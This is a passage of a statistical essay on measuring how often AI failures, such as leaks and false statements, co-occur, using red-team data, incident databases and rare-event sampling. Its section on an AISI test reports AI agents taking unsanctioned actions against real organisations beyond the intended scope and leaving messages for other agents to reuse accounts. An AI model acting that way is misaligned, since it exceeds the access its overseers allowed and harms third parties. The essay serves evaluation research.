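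Chouldechova and colleagues developed their framework for single success rates. Extending it to pairs, which they don't do, requires two success criteria applied to the same reply. Let *R* be the reply to a request drawn from the chosen distribution of goals, under the chosen conditions. If s_A(*R*) is 1 when the reply contains a leak and s_B(*R*) is 1 when it contains a false statement, then:

joint success probability = P(s_A(*R*) = 1 and s_B(*R*) = 1)

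The two separate rates have to come from the same goals and conditions as the joint rate. In the earlier example of assigned failures, a report might give a 30% success rate for attempts aimed at leaks and 30% for attempts aimed at false statements. Multiplying them gives an expected joint rate of 9%, but the actual joint rate is 3%. Lift would therefore seem to be 0.33, although the two failures are independent among attempts with the same aim.

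The rule for combining tries matters even more for pairs than for single failures. Suppose two independent failures each have a 1% chance of occurring in any reply, and a tester tries each request 392 times. About 96% of requests will produce both failures somewhere among their replies, but less than 4% will produce a single reply containing both. Either figure could be reported as the rate at which an attack "achieves both failures", so testers need to specify whether both had to occur in the same reply.

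### Failures that nobody scored

In most red-team tests, a person or program gives one yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply fulfilled the harmful request. If the request was for someone's private data, and the reply disclosed it along with an invented criminal record, the judge will report a success but won't note the false statement. A failure missing from the results may therefore still have occurred.

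If judges score each attempt only for its assigned failure, an analyst who treats unscored failures as absent will never find a double failure. In the 1,000 attempts with assigned failures, the judges would record 150 leaks and 150 false statements, none of them in the same attempt. Entering the blanks as "no" gives 0 attempts with both failures, 150 with only a leak, 150 with only a false statement and 700 with neither. The odds ratio is then 0, even though 30 of the attempts contained both failures. The blanks should count as missing data until someone scores the replies for the other failure.

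The two failures in the running example are hard to tell apart in one case from the 2022 data. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that sought personal information. When they reviewed possible personal details in the transcripts, some of the addresses seemed to be made up by the model. A judge that only checked for an address would record such a reply as a leak, when the failure may have been a false statement.

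The topic tags in that dataset do not solve the problem, and not only because they describe what the attacker wanted. Three reviewers read each of the 1,000 sampled transcripts, and each could choose at most two of 20 tags. Two tags on one transcript may therefore mean that two reviewers described the same topic differently. The sample also had 500 attacks on each of two models, while the full dataset had 17,739 attacks on one and 3,081 on the other. Pooling the tags gives the two models equal weight, so the mix of cases differs from that in the full dataset.

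Whether a reply counts as containing a pair of failures can depend on the success criteria. A model may answer a dangerous request with made-up instructions that wouldn't work. The practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues were unsure whether to call this harmful because the model engaged with the request, or harmless because nobody could use the answer. If engagement is enough, the reply contains two failures, harmful compliance and a false statement. If the answer must be accurate to count as harmful, the reply contains only a false statement, and a reply made up entirely of false instructions can never contain both failures.

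Researchers who still have the transcripts can score every reply for both failures, but they then have to deal with errors by two judges. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for one. If α is the true success probability, and the judge makes the same kinds of errors on all replies, then:

expected attack success rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

A judge's true positive rate is the share of real failures that it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose one judge looks for leaks and another looks for false statements in 1,000 replies, of which 200 contain only a leak, 200 contain only a false statement, and none contain both. If each judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors are unrelated, about 20 replies will still be flagged for both failures.

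Errors can also create a positive association if one failure causes a judge to wrongly detect the other. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues in which widely used judges classified some fabricated replies as successful attacks. Suppose a judge mislabels as leaks 10% of the 160 replies with only a false statement in the unselected table of 1,000 attempts. The "both" cell then rises from 40 to 56 and the odds ratio becomes about 1.6, although the failures are independent.

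### Test prompts and ordinary prompts

Even without these selection steps, a campaign's results would apply only to the prompts it used. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's research group, compared two well-known prompt collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Her paper concerns single harm rates, not pairs of failures.

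She measured how similar the prompts were by word frequency and by meaning, as represented by a neural network. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by word frequency and 0.19 by meaning. Their average similarity to real queries was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

Kaur also calculated distances between the sets as a whole. On this measure, AdvBench and HarmBench differ from each other (0.014 to 0.022) about as much as they differ from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). The rate of a pair in one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in the other, and a pair found in both isn't necessarily common in general use.

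Kaur cautions that the comparison is limited because LMSYS-Chat-1M contains mostly ordinary use, whereas real traffic also includes misuse and deliberate attacks. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries but close to what attackers send, as their designers intended. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

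The comparison is also about prompts rather than failures. Two very different sets of prompts could produce the same joint rate, but nothing guarantees it. Kaur argues that a result on test prompts sets no limit on harm in use without some assumption linking the two. If the harm occurs only with a kind of prompt that is rare in the test but common in use, the test can find no harm while users encounter it often. The same holds for pairs of failures. For example, a chatbot might combine leaks with false statements mainly when people ask about their neighbours, which few testers would think to include. Reweighting the test to resemble real use would not help if it contained no such questions.

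### Counting runs, actions or the whole event

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks, with live internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. The report also gives the number of runs for the two models involved, so the rates can be broken down.

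| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs affected | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% | 16 |

An incident database would leave out the 112 runs without an unsanctioned action, but they are needed to calculate that 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, were affected. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, which is correct as a rate of actions per run, but reading it as the share of runs affected would almost double the estimate.

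The choice of what counts as a case matters more for pairs of failures. If each action is a case, deceiving a project's maintainer and submitting malicious code to the project are two cases with one failure each, so they don't co-occur. If each run is a case, the two failures co-occur whenever one agent does both in the same run. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) covers the entire event, so failures by different agents count as co-occurring, as with the Hugging Face breach. In Incident 1633, this includes failures by models from two different companies.

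Even when the number of runs is known, the total number of actions doesn't determine how often two failures occur in the same run. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread over nine runs, so between one and eight of those runs had more than one action. Together, between two and nine of the 122 runs (1.6% to 7.4%) had at least two actions. The share with two different types of failure could be even lower, because two actions in a run may be of the same type. Calculating that share requires a list of the actions in each run.

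The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. Some task prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. A faulty prompt could lead to several kinds of failure in the same run, and pooling runs with faulty and correct prompts could make those failures look more closely linked than they are. Faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

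Whether an action counts as unsanctioned also depends on the test's rules. OpenAI notes that AISI intended to authorise attacks only within the simulated networks. The prompt named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access. A test with clearer instructions might have produced a different rate. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

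A much larger denominator can be less useful if most of the runs had no opportunity to fail. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. But Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access and got it through a misconfiguration, so runs without that fault could hardly have produced such an incident. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with a working connection. Anthropic also counted a narrower kind of event, so we can infer little from the gap about whether one group's tests were safer.

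Kaur describes a similar problem in an older disclosure, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the documentation doesn't include the number of harmful replies. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled replies were affected. A joint count by prompt would be even harder to interpret, because a leak in one reply and a false statement in another would put the prompt in the "both" cell even if no user could receive the two together.

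### What red teaming can establish about pairs

Red-teamers could fairly object that they look for failures and never promised a representative sample. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for much of the work, which they describe as a kind of existence proof. A single transcript in which a chatbot discloses a real address and invents a fact about its owner shows that the two failures can occur together in that system under the test conditions. Choosing which transcripts to keep can't undermine this claim, because it doesn't put failures into them. A labelling error could undermine it, so someone has to confirm that the address is real and the fact is false. A thousand more such transcripts would still not show how often the pair occurs in use.

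Comparisons can also be valid if the protocol is the same for every system. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they were attacking, so differences between workers were unlikely to favour one model consistently. To compare pairs of failures, the systems would also need to receive the same requests and produce the same number of scored replies. The judges also have to be equally reliable on each system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success probability of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

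Even when testers use the same stopping rule, two chatbots with unrelated failures can appear to differ in how strongly their failures are associated, only because one fails more often and its testers stop sooner. In the earlier example with two replies per conversation, stopping at the first failure lowered the odds ratio from 1 to 0.44 when each failure would have occurred in 20% of full conversations. If each would have occurred in 50%, the same rule lowers it to 0.33.

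A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of replies in advance and scoring all of them for both failures. If the same 1,000 requests produce 40 double failures before an update and 10 after it, and the drop is too large to be chance variation between runs, the update has made the pair less common on those requests. It may not have weakened the association between the two failures, because halving the rate of each of two independent failures would also reduce double failures from 40 to 10. To find out, the developer has to compare the odds ratios before and after the update.

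## Corrections by weighting, overlapping lists and designed samples

Selection multiplies the odds ratio by a factor that depends on four inclusion probabilities, so an analyst who knew those probabilities could reverse most of the distortion by weighting. Analysts who don't know them can use the overlap between two lists to estimate what both missed, sample a model's replies under a stated distribution of use, or draw a random sample of real use. Weighting comes from survey statistics, and the overlap method comes from ecology. AI researchers have developed the sampling methods mainly for single failures, so applying any of these corrections to pairs of failures requires extra assumptions.

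### Weighting each record

If interactions of a certain kind have a 1% chance of entering a database, each record of that kind represents 100 interactions on average. Inverse-probability weighting therefore weights each record by 1 divided by its inclusion probability. The table shows these weights applied to the earlier example of a database with no clean interactions.

| Failures present | Expected records | Inclusion probability | Weight | Estimated interactions |
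|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak and false statement | 2 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Leak only | 9.8 | 1% | 100 | 980 |
| False statement only | 19.8 | 1% | 100 | 1,980 |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | Undefined | No estimate |

The weights restore the true counts of all three kinds of failure. Double failures make up 6.3% of the raw records but 0.67% of the weighted ones, which is their true share of interactions with at least one failure.

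Weighting can't restore the clean interactions, because the database has no records of them and their weight would be 1 divided by 0. The analyst still needs outside information to calculate lift or an odds ratio. If the company discloses that the chatbot handled 100,000 interactions, subtracting the 2,980 estimated failures leaves 97,020 clean interactions, and the odds ratio is 1. An error in the total changes the odds ratio almost in proportion. An outsider who guessed 200,000 interactions would get an odds ratio of about 2, and one who guessed 50,000 would get about 0.5.

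Small numbers are another problem. The database contains two double failures on average, but has a 12% chance of containing none, which would make the weighted estimate zero. Each double failure that enters adds 10 to the estimate, so the estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 13. More data would reduce this error, but not the error from a wrong inclusion probability. An analyst who assumed that double failures had a 5% chance of entering, instead of 10%, would estimate 40 of them and double the odds ratio.

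The weights also have to reflect how likely each combination of failures is to be recorded. Suppose an analyst learns that a database covers American incidents ten times as thoroughly as Brazilian ones, and weights the records by country. This corrects the mix of countries, but if journalists favor stories that combine a leak with a falsehood, the weighted records will still contain too many such incidents. Without measured inclusion probabilities for each combination, an analyst can only try a range of assumed values.

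A related correction for red-team data weights each prompt by its topic's share of real use divided by that topic's share of the test. Suppose half of the test prompts ask about living people, compared with 5% of real prompts. If both failures occur in 4% of replies to these prompts and 0.1% of replies to other prompts, the test's joint rate is 2.05%, and weighting lowers it to about 0.3%. This works only if the test's questions about living people resemble users' questions about them. If testers wrote all of theirs to provoke a leak, the 4% will be too high, and weighting by topic won't correct it.

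### What two lists reveal about missing incidents

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the tagged share of the second group should be about the same as the share of the whole population caught the first time. With *n*₁ animals in the first group, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, this gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

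population = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For AI failures, the two groups could be two incident databases. Each combination of failures needs its own calculation, because some combinations may be more likely to be listed than others. In the following example, some incidents with a leak also involve a false statement.

| Failures present | List 1 | List 2 | On both lists | On at least one | Estimated total |
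|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak and false statement | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 33 |
| Leak only | 60 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 240 |

The two lists together contain 150 incidents with a leak, and 30 of them (20%) also involve a false statement. Among all incidents with a leak, including those on neither list, the estimated share is about 12%. It is lower because the lists seem to have caught 90% of the incidents with both failures but only half of those with a leak alone. We can infer this from the overlap, since list 1 includes 15 of the 25 incidents on list 2 with both failures (60%) but only 20 of the 80 with a leak alone (25%).

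The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches. With 15 shared single leaks instead of 20, the estimated total would be 320 and the share with both failures would be about 9%. With 25, the total would be 192 and the share about 15%.

Two databases of AI incidents are also unlikely to be independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and that the same patterns of media visibility shape both. An incident on one list is then more likely to be on the other, which increases the overlap, *m*, and makes the estimated total too low. If shared sources double the overlap, the estimate is half the true number.

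This can happen even when the lists have no sources in common, because some incidents are much better known than others. Suppose there are 100 famous incidents, each with an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance, independently for the two lists. Each list will have about 125 incidents, and about 66 will be on both. The formula then gives a total of about 236, when there are 1,000.

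Dependence between the lists makes the totals too low, but it can make the share of double failures either too high or too low. If the overlap in the table is twice what independent lists would produce in both rows, both estimates should double and the share stays at 12%. If only the double failures have this extra overlap, perhaps because they get more press coverage, their true number is about 67 and the share is 22%. If only the single leaks have it, their true number is 480 and the share is 6.5%. An analyst therefore needs to know how dependence differs between rows, and can't learn this from two lists alone.

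Aviation has far better records, but the same problem arises there. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines 128 sources into 279,485 occurrences, 10,757 of them recorded by more than one authority. It nevertheless rules out using capture-recapture to bound the number of events that every authority missed, because the two global compilations that could have served as independent lists are already part of the corpus. If one list copies everything on another and then adds more, every incident on the shorter list will also be on the longer one, so the formula will imply that the longer list is complete.

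A third list could reveal some of the dependence between the other two. It wouldn't help much if all three relied on the same news agencies, because an incident that no agency covered would be missing from every list.

Matching incidents is harder for AI than for aviation. The aviation corpus identifies 77.5% of its occurrences by aircraft registration and date, but AI incidents have no comparable identifier. Missed matches make the estimated total too high, whereas shared sources make it too low. If the analyst overlooks 5 of the 15 double failures that appear in both databases, the estimate rises from 33 to 50. The estimate also rises if one database labels an incident as a double failure and the other labels it as only a leak. Analysts should therefore match incidents before looking at their labels, then label them all by the same rules.

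Another possible second list is AIAAIC, a public repository that had 905 entries in May 2024. According to Agarwal and Nene, it takes voluntary submissions from anyone, as the AI Incident Database does, but it uses different data fields and also accepts AI-related controversies. The AI Incident Database excludes controversies that involved no harm or near harm, so an analyst would have to drop these before comparing the lists. Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, and such an estimate would still leave the "neither" cell empty.

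### Pairs that nobody has seen yet

Testers may also want to know how many kinds of failure pair they haven't found. Ecologists face the same problem with species, and Böhme (2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, which exposes bugs by feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. His paper, *STADS*, treats each kind of bug or program behaviour as a species. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample carry information about those still missing.

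For AI failures, each pair of failure modes could be a species. Let *f*₁ be the number of pairs seen exactly once, *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, and *n* the number of conversations. Two standard estimators are:

Chao: kinds of pair not yet seen ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Good-Turing: chance that the next conversation contains an unseen pair ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for 14 failure modes, which can form 91 pairs. No conversation has more than two failure modes. The developer finds 30 different pairs, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The Chao estimator suggests that at least 12 more pairs occur, and the Good-Turing estimator gives a 1.2% chance that the next conversation contains one of these unseen pairs, but neither identifies which pairs they are.

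The calculation gets harder when a conversation has three failure modes, because it then contains three pairs. Böhme describes a model for inputs that belong to several species, but the experiments (8.2 months in total, on six programs) tested the model in which each input belongs to exactly one species. Their good results are therefore weaker evidence for pairs of AI failures than for single bugs.

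The meaning of the 1.2% also depends on who produced the conversations. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's discovery rate reflects the tool's random inputs, while the same formula applied to a sample of user encounters gives a risk to users. By the same logic, red-team data give the chance that another attempt like the previous ones will find a new pair, and a user's chance of encountering one could be much lower or higher.

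Incident catalogues are even less suitable for the formula. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against applying it to a curated list with one entry per bug. Every bug on such a list appears exactly once, so the formula would give a 100% chance that the next bug found is new, however thoroughly people had searched.

The singleton share, which they present as an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 user encounters, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true risk was 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 57% of samples. A developer who needs more confidence should use a bound designed to hold in a larger share of samples.

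Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide upper bounds on the probability of unknown unknowns. Developers usually check their results as they go and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. The method produces a sequence of upper bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so a developer can check after every session and stop once the bound falls below a threshold such as 0.1%. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the bounds were tighter than those from Good-Turing, even when the Good-Turing version made no allowance for repeated checking.

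Li and colleagues let the developer define what makes a failure new, as long as more testing can't make a familiar failure count as new. A definition such as "contains two failure modes that no earlier session combined" meets this condition, so the method should work for pairs. The basic version assumes that sessions are drawn independently from the tasks the system will face in use. One extension handles sessions drawn from a different set of tasks, and another replaces some human labels with an automated judge's.

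A related method can help a developer decide whether more testing is worthwhile. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed Good-Turing formula to predict how many new items would appear in another batch of queries to a language model. The paper applies it to a model's knowledge, but the items could also be failure pairs.

### Sampling a model for rare failures

Researchers who can run the model can generate new replies and estimate how often an unwanted one occurs, without relying on records of past failures. Ordinary sampling can take thousands of replies to produce one case of a rare failure. Several recent methods need fewer replies, or extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of uses.

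Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. Their method converts each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*), fits a straight line to the ten highest values from a small evaluation, and extends the line to the number of queries in deployment.

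They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using older Claude models. From evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

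These forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users' questions change. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test. This is sensible for ordinary users but less so for attackers, because attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

To forecast how often failures A and B occur together, a researcher would count a reply as a case only if it contains both. Separate forecasts for A and B aren't enough, because the queries most likely to produce a leak may not be the ones most likely to produce a false statement. Multiplying the average rates can also give an estimate that is far off. Suppose 1% of queries have a 10% chance of producing each failure, and the other 99% have a 0.1% chance, with the failures independent for any given query. Each failure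 then occurs in about 0.2% of replies. Both occur in about 0.01% of replies, nearly all of them to the risky queries, and this joint rate is about 25 times the product of the two averages.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples by deliberately making the model less safe. They alter its internal activations to produce a "proposal" model that gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model:

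estimated probability = average of (original probability / proposal probability) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

This is importance sampling, which works much like inverse-probability weighting, except that the researchers can calculate the probabilities because they have both models. It also shares weighting's limitation, which here means that the proposal model must be able to produce every reply the original could. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour.

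The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This matters because harmful replies to any one query can be very rare. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful reply.

Wording also had a large effect. Rephrasing one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to a population of prompts. Angell and colleagues propose modelling the distribution of chatbot use and estimating failure rates under it, but leave this to future work.

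Their method could handle pairs of failures with a small change to the scoring. In their tests of sycophancy and hallucination, a judge already had to score a reply at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Requiring both a data leak and a false statement would be a similar rule. Researchers could also score every sampled reply for both failures and add up the weights in each of the four cells (both failures, only the first, only the second, or neither) to get an odds ratio. But a proposal model altered to leak data may rarely make false statements. The estimate for the pair would then depend on a few replies with large weights, so the researchers would need a proposal model that makes the combination more likely.

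Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample all text from the original model, without a proposal model. They generate many replies in parallel, each with an equal starting weight, and pause several times to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. At each pause, they copy replies in sparse groups, drop some from crowded ones, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members. Their estimate is the total weight of the final replies that contain the event, and they prove that it is unbiased however they group the replies.

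In one test, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. Ordinary sampling with about a million stories put its probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The version of the new method that came closest to this figure averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, using 14,336 samples per run. The match is limited evidence of accuracy, because the million stories must have included only about 13 toxic ones and the reported spread across the new method's 40 runs was larger than the estimate itself. When the researchers grouped replies at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story, so an unbiased method can still be useless in a single run.

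Their test of changing definitions is more relevant to pairs. They collected samples using one definition of toxicity, then lowered the threshold so that more stories counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, estimates from the old samples were within about 2% of the reference for the versions that used the model's internal activations, and within 14% for the version that didn't. Two methods that used proposal models, including the one from Angell and colleagues, were off by about 60%.

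Narrowing the event from "leak" to "leak and false statement" is less of a problem, because samples collected for leaks can already include replies with both failures, though perhaps only a few. But estimating an odds ratio also requires replies without a leak. A proposal distribution that concentrates on leaks will produce few of these, and an ideal one would produce none. Weighted ensemble sampling can in principle retain all four combinations of leak and false statement, so a researcher could add a second type of failure to the analysis after collecting the data.

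The rate under repeated attacks needs a further adjustment, because it depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance per try follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries, *N*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately:

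success rate after *N* tries = 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here *C* and α depend on the shape of the curve. Feng and colleagues estimated α from 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the success rate after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible to break.

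The fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and a pair of failures needs its own fit. Suppose that, for each request, failures A and B have the same chance per try and occur independently. The chance of getting both in one reply is then the square of that chance, which halves the exponent α. If α is 0.4 for each failure, going from 100 to 1,000 tries reduces the share of requests that have never produced that failure by about 60%, but reduces the share that have never produced both in one reply by only about 37%. Using the single-failure curve for the pair would overstate how quickly the pair's share falls.

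### Labelling a sample of ordinary use

A developer with access to usage logs can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing interactions at random and checking each one for every failure mode. All four cells then have the same inclusion probability, so the selection bias factor is 1. However, random samples contain few examples of rare pairs. In the running example, a sample of 5,000 interactions would contain 50 leaks and 100 false statements, but only one interaction with both.

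The developer can do much better with the same number of labels by running an automated screen first. Suppose the screen flags 3,000 of the 100,000 interactions, and reviewers label all 3,000 and a random 2,000 of the rest.

| Failures present | Flagged (all labelled) | Not flagged | Expected in the sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak and false statement | 18 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Leak only | 880 | 100 | 2.1 |
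| False statement only | 1,700 | 280 | 5.8 |
| Neither | 402 | 96,618 | 1,992 |

The reviewers find 18 double failures instead of one. Each interaction they label from the unflagged group has a weight of 48.5, because they read 2,000 of the 97,000. The developer chose the inclusion probabilities, so they are known, and none is zero.

This design's estimates are right on average, but a single one can still be far off. There is a 96% chance that the sample misses both of the unflagged double failures, which gives an estimate of 18. If it catches one, the estimate jumps to about 67. The problem gets worse as the screen misses more pairs. A developer who suspects that the screen misses many should label more of the unflagged interactions, or use a second screen that detects different signs.

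A smaller random sample can also calibrate a larger biased dataset. In 10,000 random interactions, the developer would expect about 100 leaks and 200 false statements, enough to estimate their separate rates reasonably well. Multiplying those rates gives the joint rate expected if the failures were independent, which an incident database can't provide. But the sample would contain only about two double failures, and most likely neither would be in the database. The analyst therefore couldn't estimate how much more likely double failures are to be reported, which is needed to weight the database. Finding ten reported double failures would take about 500,000 random interactions.

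Calibration is more practical for correcting an automated judge. In the earlier example, a formatting problem led a judge to count about 120 double failures when there were 20. Human reviewers could check all 120 in an afternoon or two, and a random sample of the remaining interactions would help estimate how many the judge had missed. Checking the judge's accuracy on each type of failure separately would not be enough to correct the joint count.

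Developers can do this before a full release. Li and colleagues describe how Williams and colleagues (2026) run a new model on a stream of user interactions to approximate deployment, then audit the results to estimate how often known failures occur. Labelling each session for every failure mode would extend these estimates to pairs of failures. Outside researchers could do something similar with LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection that Kaur used, but the results would apply only to the people who used the service it came from and the models offered there at the time.

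### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Data it needs | Main weakness for pairs | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Inclusion probability for each combination of failures | Can't restore a cell with zero inclusion | Survey statistics |
| Capture-recapture | Two independent lists with matched incidents | Shared news sources make totals too low | Animal populations and software faults |
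| Rare-event sampling | Access to the model, a judge and a distribution of prompts | Few replies may contain both failures | Single AI behaviours |
| Random sample of use | Usage logs and labels for every failure mode | Needs many labels when the pair is rare | Rates of single AI failures |

Jones et al., Angell et al., Liu et al. and Feng et al. each estimate the probability of one kind of behaviour at a time, so none has shown how well its method works on a pair of failures. A developer with usage logs should generally start with the screened random sample, because its design sets the inclusion probabilities. Rare-event sampling is better for a pair so uncommon that even screening finds only a handful of cases, or for a model that has no users yet.

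Outside researchers who have only incident databases can use capture-recapture to detect when one combination of failures is more thoroughly covered than another, but the estimated totals are doubtful because the databases share news sources. Weighting would be far more useful to these researchers if they could persuade a company to disclose how many interactions its system handled and how many double failures an internal audit found.

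## How much evidence to require before reporting a co-occurrence

An evidence threshold is the minimum data an analyst requires before publishing an association. Without one, an analyst who compares enough failure modes will nearly always find pairs that seem linked. Thresholds guard against chance and unreliable labels but not against biased selection. Most existing thresholds come from drug safety or from work on single failures, so analysts have to adapt them for pairs of AI failures.

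### Enough interactions to see a pair

In the running example, leaks and false statements coincide in 0.02% of interactions. A random sample of *n* interactions contains no double failure with probability (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998, or about 15,000. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of any rare event requires a sample of roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 random interactions contain no double failure, the same rule gives a 95% upper limit on the joint rate of about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is fifteen times the true rate in this example.

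A double failure doesn't show that the two failures are linked, because independent failures sometimes coincide. Suppose chance alone would produce an average of one double failure per 5,000 interactions, or three in 15,000. If the pair actually occurs twice as often as that, an analyst would expect 20 double failures in 50,000 random interactions instead of 10. Reporting an association at 16 or more gives a false alarm just under 5% of the time and detects the doubling 84% of the time. A tenfold excess takes far fewer interactions to detect. In 5,000 interactions, the analyst would expect ten double failures instead of one, and a threshold of four gives a false alarm 2% of the time and misses the excess 1% of the time. These calculations treat the separate failure rates as known.

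### What a clean test is worth

Red-teamers often report that a test found nothing. Kaur measures the value of such a result with the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses under a fixed testing budget. One hypothesis is an elevated harm rate, *p*₁, and the other is an acceptable rate, *p*₀. If *n* prompts produce no harm, the odds of the elevated rate are multiplied by:

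((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ

A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor of 0.1 reduces them tenfold. A clean result is the most reassuring one possible, so the value of this formula at the largest feasible *n* is the most reassurance the data can provide.

Kaur's example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The factor is 0.77, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the elevated rate a probability of about 44% afterward.

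The formula for single harms also applies to joint events, but a test large enough for each failure separately can provide almost no evidence about the combination. Suppose two failures each occur in 1% of replies, and a developer wants evidence that an update has halved the rate. 520 prompts without a given failure shift the odds nearly fourteenfold towards the lower rate for that failure. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 0.01% of replies, and 520 prompts without the pair shift the odds towards half that rate by only 3%. A tenfold shift takes 458 such prompts for one failure and about 46,000 for the pair.

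Finding evidence against a very strong link takes less data. In the running example, the joint rate is 0.02% if the failures are independent and 0.2% if they coincide ten times as often as they would by chance. If 520 random interactions contain no double failure, the odds of the strong link fall by a factor of about 2.6. One double failure among the 520 would raise them by a factor of about 3.9.

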